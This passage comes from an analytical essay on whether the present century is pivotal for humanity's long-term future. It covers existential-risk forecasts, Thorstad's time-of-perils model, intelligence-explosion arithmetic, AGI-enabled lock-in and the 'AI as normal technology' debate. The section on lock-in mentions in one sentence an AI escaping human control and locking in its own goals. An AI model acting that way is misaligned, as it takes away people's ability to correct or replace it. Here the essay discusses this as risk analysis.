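Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters', since they cover twenty more years and include disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. That can hardly explain why his figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times theirs. Both Ord and the superforecasters thought AI much more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. They gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe on that scale, which is close to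 the rate over the last two thousand years, so by that measure they expected a fairly normal century.

Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes's rule requires. They suggest that people instead looked for confirmation of what they already believed, especially when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

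There are other reasons to be cautious about both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members discuss existential risk a great deal, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought, though this was only his opinion, that the tournament's participants were less easily swayed.

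People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the best fifth of the experts on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Better judges might worry less, but superforecasters might also have had an advantage on this measure because they form a small community and know one another's opinions.

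By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000.

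The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Underestimating AI progress doesn't explain most of the disagreement either. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters were asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

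The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Because informed people disagree so widely, "risk is high now" is a reasonable opinion but not an established fact. But even the superforecasters' 1% is far above any plausible natural rate, which supports the more modest claim that people have made the world more dangerous.

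### How much future a constant risk leaves

Suppose Ord is right about this century. What that implies about the longer future depends on what happens to the risk afterwards, as Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows with a model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same chance *r* of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

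*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If *r* is one in six, the future is worth five centuries like ours, and the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. If the yearly risk implied by the tournament's extinction forecasts stayed the same in every later century, the future would be worth about 12 centuries on the experts' forecast and 77 on the superforecasters'. At Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be worth nearly a million years.

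Next suppose that people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change any later risk. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures the century itself, worth *v*, and the expected future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Together these come to *v* ÷ *r*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out, because in a more dangerous world there is more harm to prevent but also less future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Removing all danger from this century would gain just one century's worth, because the same danger would return in the next.

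Making each century more valuable than the last helps less than one might expect. Suppose the value grows with the square of the number of centuries, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000. Reducing the risk in every century doesn't help much either. Cutting a 20% risk by nine tenths in all future centuries would gain 45 centuries' worth of value, which is large by ordinary standards but tiny compared with the billions of years that Parfit had in mind.

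The time of perils changes these results. Let the high risk *r* last for *N* centuries and then drop to a much lower level *s* for good. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The term before the plus sign is what people gain while the danger lasts, which is at most one century's worth. The term after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

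| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.) The gain is large only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do a great deal to stay alive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

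Both papers use the model to question whether reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. They don't show that it would be worthless, and its expected value can be very large even if risk probably won't fall. Suppose there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% per century for ever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after two centuries. The expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still the value of about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Thorstad accepts this in a forum discussion, where he says that a credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils would take five orders of magnitude off the value of longtermist work. That might still leave many orders of magnitude. But a large expected value does not make the time of perils likely, and anyone who claims that we live in one has to argue that the danger will pass.

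### Reasons why the danger might pass

Ord and Sagan think the risk is high because people have new technologies with unprecedented power to destroy. People will presumably keep inventing such technologies, so the same reasoning suggests later centuries will be more dangerous than this one. Anyone who expects lasting safety therefore has to show why our ability to protect ourselves will overtake our power to destroy and stay ahead of it.

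Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord compares it to an adolescent who could mature by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals became no better. Thorstad mainly objects that neither explains why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk by enough. He tests unity with a rough calculation. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government uniting everyone would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as the governments of those countries are. He estimates that its reason to prevent extinction would be at most twenty times as strong, while safety requires the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

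This probably underrates unity. Much of the danger from weapons comes from rivalry between states, and a united world would have less reason to build them. But unity would do little to stop a small group with a home-made virus.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason in a 2020 working paper. As countries grow richer, their pollution often rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. He argued that existential risk could follow the same course. In his model,

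risk = constant × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β

where *C* is the output of ordinary goods, *H* is the output of goods that make people safer, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. The richer people are, the less they gain from buying more and the more they lose by dying, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a time, perhaps for centuries, and then falls towards zero.

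Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Advances in technology make engineered pathogens and AI more dangerous, and safety research can itself create dangerous technology. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, which is why Ord opposes developing such machines. The result also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians rarely look far beyond the next election. Both objections to the proof seem right to me, but rich countries spend more on safety than poor ones, so some of the effect is probably real.

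The most common proposal is to settle other planets. "Every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring," Sagan wrote, and Elon Musk has given survival as a main reason for going to Mars. A second planet would be excellent protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two worlds in quick succession. But natural causes contribute only 1 in 10,000 to Ord's estimate, so removing them completely would lower his total from about 16.67% to 16.66%.

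A colony on Mars would give much less protection against someone who meant to reach it. Thorstad asks whether a machine powerful enough to control all life on Earth would really "find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". People who designed a pathogen to kill everyone could try to send it to Mars too. Distance would help once people lived around other stars, because a threat might take years to arrive. Thorstad thinks that stage is many millennia away, too late to make the dangerous period short.

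The researcher Carl Shulman gave the broadest case for lasting safety in a forum comment in September 2022. Pablo, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes his seven reasons for thinking it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives:

- Wealth and technology will protect people against all natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will protect them against biological threats.
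- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter that follows.
- Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Space settlement will keep a local disaster from destroying everyone.
- AI that shares human aims will block AI that does not.
- Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

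Each item is an assertion of about a line, but the one about biological threats already has some support. In his 2024 talk, Ord described machines that can read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water to detect a new pathogen before anyone shows symptoms. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. These measures work against engineered pathogens as well as natural ones, require little of the public, and can't easily be turned into weapons.

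The seven reasons are stronger together than space settlement alone, because each danger may need its own remedy. But the remedies all have to work. If people eliminated every other danger but the risk from AI stayed at Ord's 1 in 10 in every century, the future would still be worth only nine centuries.

The last reason is the most important because only it explains why safety would last. Shulman expects the world to move between situations until it happens to enter a stable one, and then to stay there. That would be a form of lock-in, and the argument does not guarantee that the stable state would be good. A permanent tyranny would also keep the peace, and Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe. Thorstad counts AI among the main dangers, but for lack of space he sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity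 able to manage the risks. He therefore does not answer Shulman's suggestion that AI could make safety last.

### Dangerous without being unique

If none of these mechanisms works and the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity has about five centuries left on average. At today's rate of births, about 65 billion more people would be born, fewer than have already lived. MacAskill's version of the hinge hypothesis requires an astronomical number of future people, and Mogensen's requires an astronomical expected number, so both would be false.

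If the risk stayed constant, the centuries after 1945 would still differ from all those before them, but ours would not stand out among them. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, reducing a century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whichever century it is. People alive in 2226 would face the same danger as we do and gain as much by reducing it. Palmer's remark that the world "doesn't stay saved" fits this situation, although most of the dangers she has in mind would leave survivors. MacAskill points out that if the risk kept rising instead, some later and more dangerous time might be more important than ours.

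Even if the time of perils ends, our century need not be the decisive one. If the danger lasts ten centuries, people who reduce it now must rely on nine later centuries going well before their success can lead to lasting safety, while people near the end have fewer centuries left to survive. Thorstad's table, read from right to left, shows that with a later risk of 0.01%, the same cut in risk is worth about six times as much two centuries before safety as ten centuries before.

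## The argument from artificial intelligence

The case for AI as a unique transition combines Shulman's hope that AI could hold the world in one stable state with the possibility that AI, if it automates research, could compress a century of change into a decade. If AI also lets some group or system keep its values in force indefinitely, the decisions made in that decade could last as long as civilisation does.

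Either half of the argument could be true without the other. A decade of rapid invention could leave the long-run future as open as before, and a government could lock in its values with machines that took a hundred years to develop. The hinge hypothesis depends more on lock-in, or something equally permanent, than on speed. Speed matters because the decisive choices would then fall within the lifetimes of people now alive, who would have little time to make them.

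### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the inventions and discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only a day to decide, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

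Technological progress would speed up, but people would not think faster, and parliaments and courts would keep their schedules. If everything sped up equally, only the dates of events would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which inventions appear at their usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI takes over the work of improving AI, could bring such a decade about. Their argument depends on how fast the supply of research labour would grow. When they wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. The number of AI workers of that ability that companies could run was therefore growing by

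2.5 × 10 = 25 times a year

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Comparing this with AI's growth means little while AI cannot do most of a researcher's job, because running more copies of a system that can't choose good research questions doesn't give it that ability. The comparison starts to matter when AI contributes as much to research in total as humans do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible within one.

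Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and people who work in parallel get in one another's way. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

rate of progress = constant × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

where *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology so far, a λ below one allows for duplicated work, and β measures how much harder discoveries become. With a model of this type, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. That is about 90% a year.

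In their conservative scenario, companies run out of power for bigger training runs just as AI catches up with human researchers, and AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year. Over a decade that still comes to 5^10, or nearly ten million-fold. (They later give ten billion-fold for what seems to be the same scenario, but the lower figure is enough for their argument.)

AI could also drive its own improvement. As a simplified picture, suppose that doubling the performance of AI software doubles the research effort that goes into it, and that this extra effort brings *r* further doublings. Those bring *r*^2 more, and so on. If *r* is below one, the total number of doublings is

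1 + *r* + *r*^2 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, performance improves fourfold before the process dies out. If *r* is one or more, improvement continues until it reaches a physical limit. Estimates from several areas of software suggest that doubling research effort more than doubles performance, which would put *r* above one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining loop, but their conservative scenario does not assume one.

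However, research takes equipment and time as well as thought. Chemists need laboratories, engineers need pilot plants, and cleverer designers cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the growth they require to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

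That allowance is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If research needs both thinking and experiments, and neither can replace the other, no amount of thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that fast enough progress in mathematics and computer science could bring the average across fields up to a century's worth even if medicine stood still. The arithmetic is right, but such a decade would be much less disruptive than the one they ask readers to imagine, which includes the atomic bomb, a product of laboratories and enormous factories. The objection is weaker for lock-in, because several technologies that could make it possible, such as automated surveillance, are largely software.

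### How a regime could last

Regimes have ended because rulers died, successors had different goals, officials disobeyed or rivals invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could remove these causes.

Computers can copy a file exactly and correct any errors. A regime could therefore preserve a detailed account of its values, or even digital minds that hold them. If later officials disagreed about what the founders had meant, they could restart an unchanged copy of such a mind and ask it. AI systems could run the army and the civil service without growing old or changing sides, and backups in distant places would survive natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution like this could pursue almost any set of values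 for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it initially had the support of most of the world's economic and military power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways in which people could make institutions or values last. A dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who might desert, but an automated army would obey. Two countries could bind their armies to a treaty that AI would enforce for ever, even if both came to regret it. Parents might alter their children's minds so that the children could never abandon the family's religion. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

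All this would be possible, but there are several reasons to doubt that it will happen. Power is now spread among more than 190 states, some with nuclear weapons, and a regime with strong rivals can lose a war whatever its officials believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead could become an overwhelming one.

Lock-in by a ruler also requires engineers to give AI systems exactly the values the ruler wants, which nobody can reliably do today. If that remained true, the ruler's plan would fail, although an AI that escaped human control might lock in whatever goals it had. Even a perfect copy of the founders' values may not clearly answer a question that first arises in a million years, and a restarted mind's answer could depend on how officials worded the question. Many people would also not want to fix their values permanently, because they hope to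 learn more. Their reluctance makes lock-in less likely, but it gives little protection if someone who doesn't share it gains control.

Lock-in would make the period in which it happens pivotal. For people alive now to be influential as well, they must be able to affect who gains control and under what rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they can, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, or by agreeing to share power before anyone has a decisive lead. But if AGI or lock-in is two centuries away, people living closer to it will probably understand it better and have more influence over it.

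### MacAskill's change of view

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill explained why he had lost confidence in the reasoning behind his scepticism towards the hinge hypothesis. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, but he did not go as far as saying that the hinge hypothesis is true.

His earlier reasoning had relied on the *outside view*, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. On that view, we are very unlikely to live at a crucial moment, and technology will probably keep advancing at the steady pace of the past century. The *inside view* means forecasting from a model of how a particular process works. In January and February 2020, for instance, anyone who took the exponential growth of Covid-19 cases seriously could see that daily life would soon have to change, although a long record of ordinary years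 suggested otherwise.

MacAskill had been comparing the inside view with the outside view, and he thought that certain people around him who used the inside view had consistently been right. In his view, they had done better on the course of the pandemic, the date of the vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of them had bet money on their forecasts and earned far higher returns than the market. He admitted that his comparison was informal, which he regretted, and that he held many views that superforecasters do not share.

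He chose the cases from a community he belongs to, after he knew how they had turned out, so the list has the same flaw as a list of failed alarms. The forecasts also covered months or years, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone can foresee what will last for a million years.

A good record cannot overcome MacAskill's original prior either. In the earlier illustration, someone 99% sure of their own reasoning was still 10,000 times as likely to be mistaken as to be right about living at the hinge. If a run of successes raised their confidence to 99.9%, that ratio would still be 1,000 to one. Anyone who follows his change of view as far as concluding that we live at the hinge must therefore also adopt a less extreme prior, as Ord and Mogensen had urged for other reasons. The original prior does not count against the belief that AI will advance quickly this decade.

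MacAskill's other argument is that AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. If spending on AI made up 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed the whole of world output within five years, so the tripling would have to stop before then. Investment drives much of the progress in AI, so the years of rapid expansion should bring more progress than the years after them.

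This argument gives good reason to think AGI is more likely in the next decade than in the one after. It also implies that if the expansion ends without AGI, progress may slow and AGI could still be a long way off. Railways and electricity also grew from almost nothing to a large share of the economy. The argument therefore shows that these years are special for AI, but they would be special for the whole of history only if they led to something like lock-in.

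### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main opposing view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades and through many choices by people and institutions. They do not mean the change will be small. Narayanan compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk in Seoul on 9 July 2026.

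The comparison with the Industrial Revolution separates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim from Palmer's. The Industrial Revolution was one of the two most extreme technological changes in history, so a person could agree with them that AI will not bring a sudden break and still think that this is an extraordinary age.

They distinguish *invention*, *innovation* and *diffusion*. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people gradually adopt them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave the example of large language models, which companies built into code editors that individuals then used to make simple apps. After early adoption, he says, there is a slower stage in which organisations restructure around the technology.

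The history of electric power shows why that stage takes so long. Early factories had one big steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. They gained much more after they realised they could deliver power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around the assembly line. According to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where Narayanan published his talk, this took 40 years and required new ways of training, hiring and firing workers. He thinks the equivalent stage has hardly begun for AI.

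The September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology concludes that if the delays come from diffusion, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in the normal view. This is consistent, but it means that most of the evidence people cite against the view cannot count against it.

Reliability is one of the barriers. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A company could hand over work to the first agent but hardly to the second. The tests that Narayanan's team examined didn't distinguish between them. The team measured models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan hopes reliability will continue to improve, and the study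 doesn't show that it can't.

Software offers the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI early. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can be held accountable for. AI mainly speeds up the coding, which Narayanan estimates is about a third of the work. He adds that demand can grow when a task becomes cheaper. Radiologist employment has risen since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct in five years.

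These cases show that AI can take over part of a job without reducing the number of people who do it. They are weaker evidence about an AI that could do the whole job, including decisions and delivery. The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness, because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help to reorganise a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI will remove the remaining obstacles. Narayanan accepts that AI may soon be able to build its own successor, and thinks AI could then become much faster and more efficient because software can check these gains. But creativity is harder to check and so harder to train. Even a brilliant AI would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and no intelligence could predict the exact weather a year ahead. He also argues that tools have done more than biology to raise human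 ability, so better AI will make the people who use it more capable as well.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the opposing side. It disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. It also rejects the idea that people could keep such systems safe by controlling them, without first making sure the systems have the right goals.

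### What the two camps agree on

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and quickly reach superintelligence. In November 2025 three of the scenario's authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its key term is "strong AGI", an AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything they do, but faster and more cheaply.

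Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree less than their titles suggest, mostly about whether a laboratory can develop strong AGI soon.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
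| Will AI match experts on most existing tests? | Possibly by 2027 or 2028 | Possibly by 2027 or 2028 |
| What do high scores mean? | On some tests, that automated AI research is getting closer | Little about whether AI can do the job |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Limits outside the laboratory still hold it back |
| Will AI reliably book a flight in 2029? | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

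After publishing *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his two co-authors pushed their median dates back by two to four years. Kokotajlo's record supports both sides. The guide in *AI as Normal Technology* calls the technological predictions in his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 eerily accurate, but he has conceded that his predictions about the effects on society mostly got the direction wrong. The inside view was thus less reliable for social consequences, the subject of the hinge hypothesis, than for capabilities.

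### The evidence up to October 2026

AI has improved about as fast as anyone expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

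MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months and extrapolated that AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within three to six years (2028 to 2031). In METR's January table, the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days, though a later correction lowered the recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter horizon that requires 80% success.

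A working month is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings from 16 hours. The horizon would reach a month in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months from March 2026, when METR tested the model, and in early 2028 if it doubled every seven. But an AI that fails half the time is unreliable in the way Narayanan describes, and tasks with a clear goal are easier than most of what people do in a month.

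Test scores have risen, but both camps said they might, so the rise is poor evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on one that used features designed by OpenAI.

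Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into one index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The best score has continued to rise at roughly that pace, from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. The scores show one clear acceleration, but so far no sign of the continuing acceleration that a feedback loop would produce.

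In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervise the work. If the figure is roughly right, much of the company's research process changed in half a year. The effect of this change on the pace of progress may not be visible yet, because new methods take months to reach a finished model.

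AI agents looked less impressive in an independent test. As Narayanan explained in Seoul, his team gave the agents a few thousand dollars and a research question whose answer other scientists had found but not yet published, so that those scientists could judge the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering, but that the judges rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample. The team's own summary, which AI as Normal Technology lists under August 2026, is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

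Both camps had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors. If most of the manuscripts hold up, the forecast was too cautious for mathematics. That would be consistent with Narayanan's account, because mathematics is the field where results are easiest to check.

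Narayanan and Kapoor differ more clearly from their opponents in predicting that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This counts against the prediction but doesn't directly refute it, because donors may feel that giving serves their interests.

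Economic evidence has supported the view that the present is a normal period of history. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, September 2026).

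Narayanan's estimate that coding is a third of the work predicts almost exactly this gap. If engineers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, they can finish

1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.27

times as many products, an increase of 27%. Even if the coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 50%. The match is partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range and activity is not the same as speed. It also describes tools that leave the deciding and delivering to people, and the authors of *AI 2027* agree that such tools have normal effects.

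### What forecasters expect

Some people at AI companies expect a break with the past soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that a new class of technology could arrive within two years and bring more change than anyone alive has experienced. He added that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible. Clark knows the technology well, but his company needs investors to believe in it.

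The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

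These dates are much later than MacAskill's three to five years, but they do not suggest an ordinary century. If we are considering the next few centuries, as Parfit did, the difference between 2030 and 2050 hardly matters. The panel may also be too cautious. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as both groups did in its earlier tournament.

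### What should change a fair reader's mind

Higher test scores and slow adoption are both weak evidence for either camp over the other, because both camps expected them. Results that only one camp considers unlikely would be stronger evidence.

The case for a fast transition would become much stronger if independent scientists began to accept open-ended research by AI as equal to that of experts, or if Epoch's index rose at twice its present rate for a year or more without a matching increase in spending. It would also become much stronger if AI's reliability improved as much as its accuracy has, since that would remove the barrier companies complain about most. The guide in AI as Normal Technology concedes that its view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, and that if the view is wrong, it is probably wrong about nearly everything.

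The normal view would be more plausible if AI came to lead most of the research at the big laboratories while the index kept rising by about 15 points a year. That would suggest that progress depends on something AI can't supply, such as experiments or computing power. The view would be more plausible still if the expansion of computing power ended without producing strong AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow by a factor of about 10,000 before they meet limits on electrical power, probably within a decade.

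Evidence about lock-in would be of a different kind, and nobody publishes an index of it. Lock-in would become a more serious possibility if engineers could give an AI values that survived years of use and retraining, or if a state replaced so many of its soldiers and officials with machines that the remaining people could no longer block an order by refusing it. Later generations could still undo what this one does if military power stayed divided among rivals, or if people kept the ability to switch off and replace such systems, even if a century's worth of invention had taken place in ten years.

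## Whether to act now or leave resources to later people

Someone who wants to help the far future can spend money now or invest it for altruists born later. At a real return of 5% a year, MacAskill calculates, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return is one percentage point higher than the growth of the world economy, its share of that economy grows about sevenfold over the same period:

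1.05^200 ≈ 17,300

1.01^200 ≈ 7.3

The larger figure is relevant to a donor who wants to buy medicine, and the smaller one is relevant to a donor who has to outspend rivals, for example in politics. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries gives up very little of the future. Longtermists therefore have a reason to wait unless the present offers rare opportunities, so the hinge dispute affects what they should do now.

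In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview, Trammell explains why patient people can expect good returns. Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, so borrowers pay extra to have money early. Suppose rising incomes make it 4% more expensive each year to improve someone's life by a given amount, and people also discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. Investors then earn about 6%, and a donor who cares equally about all years can do about 2% more good for every year she waits. For example, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of buying it outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for the first century pays only about a tenth of the price to own it from then on.

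The forum post *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that poor people could invest donations themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion and they invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. If they spent it immediately, they presumably needed it more now. This is a good objection to making poor families wait for their own benefit, but it is weaker when the money is meant to protect people who will live in 2126 or much later, because they have no say in how it is used today.

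### What a European in 1600 could have done

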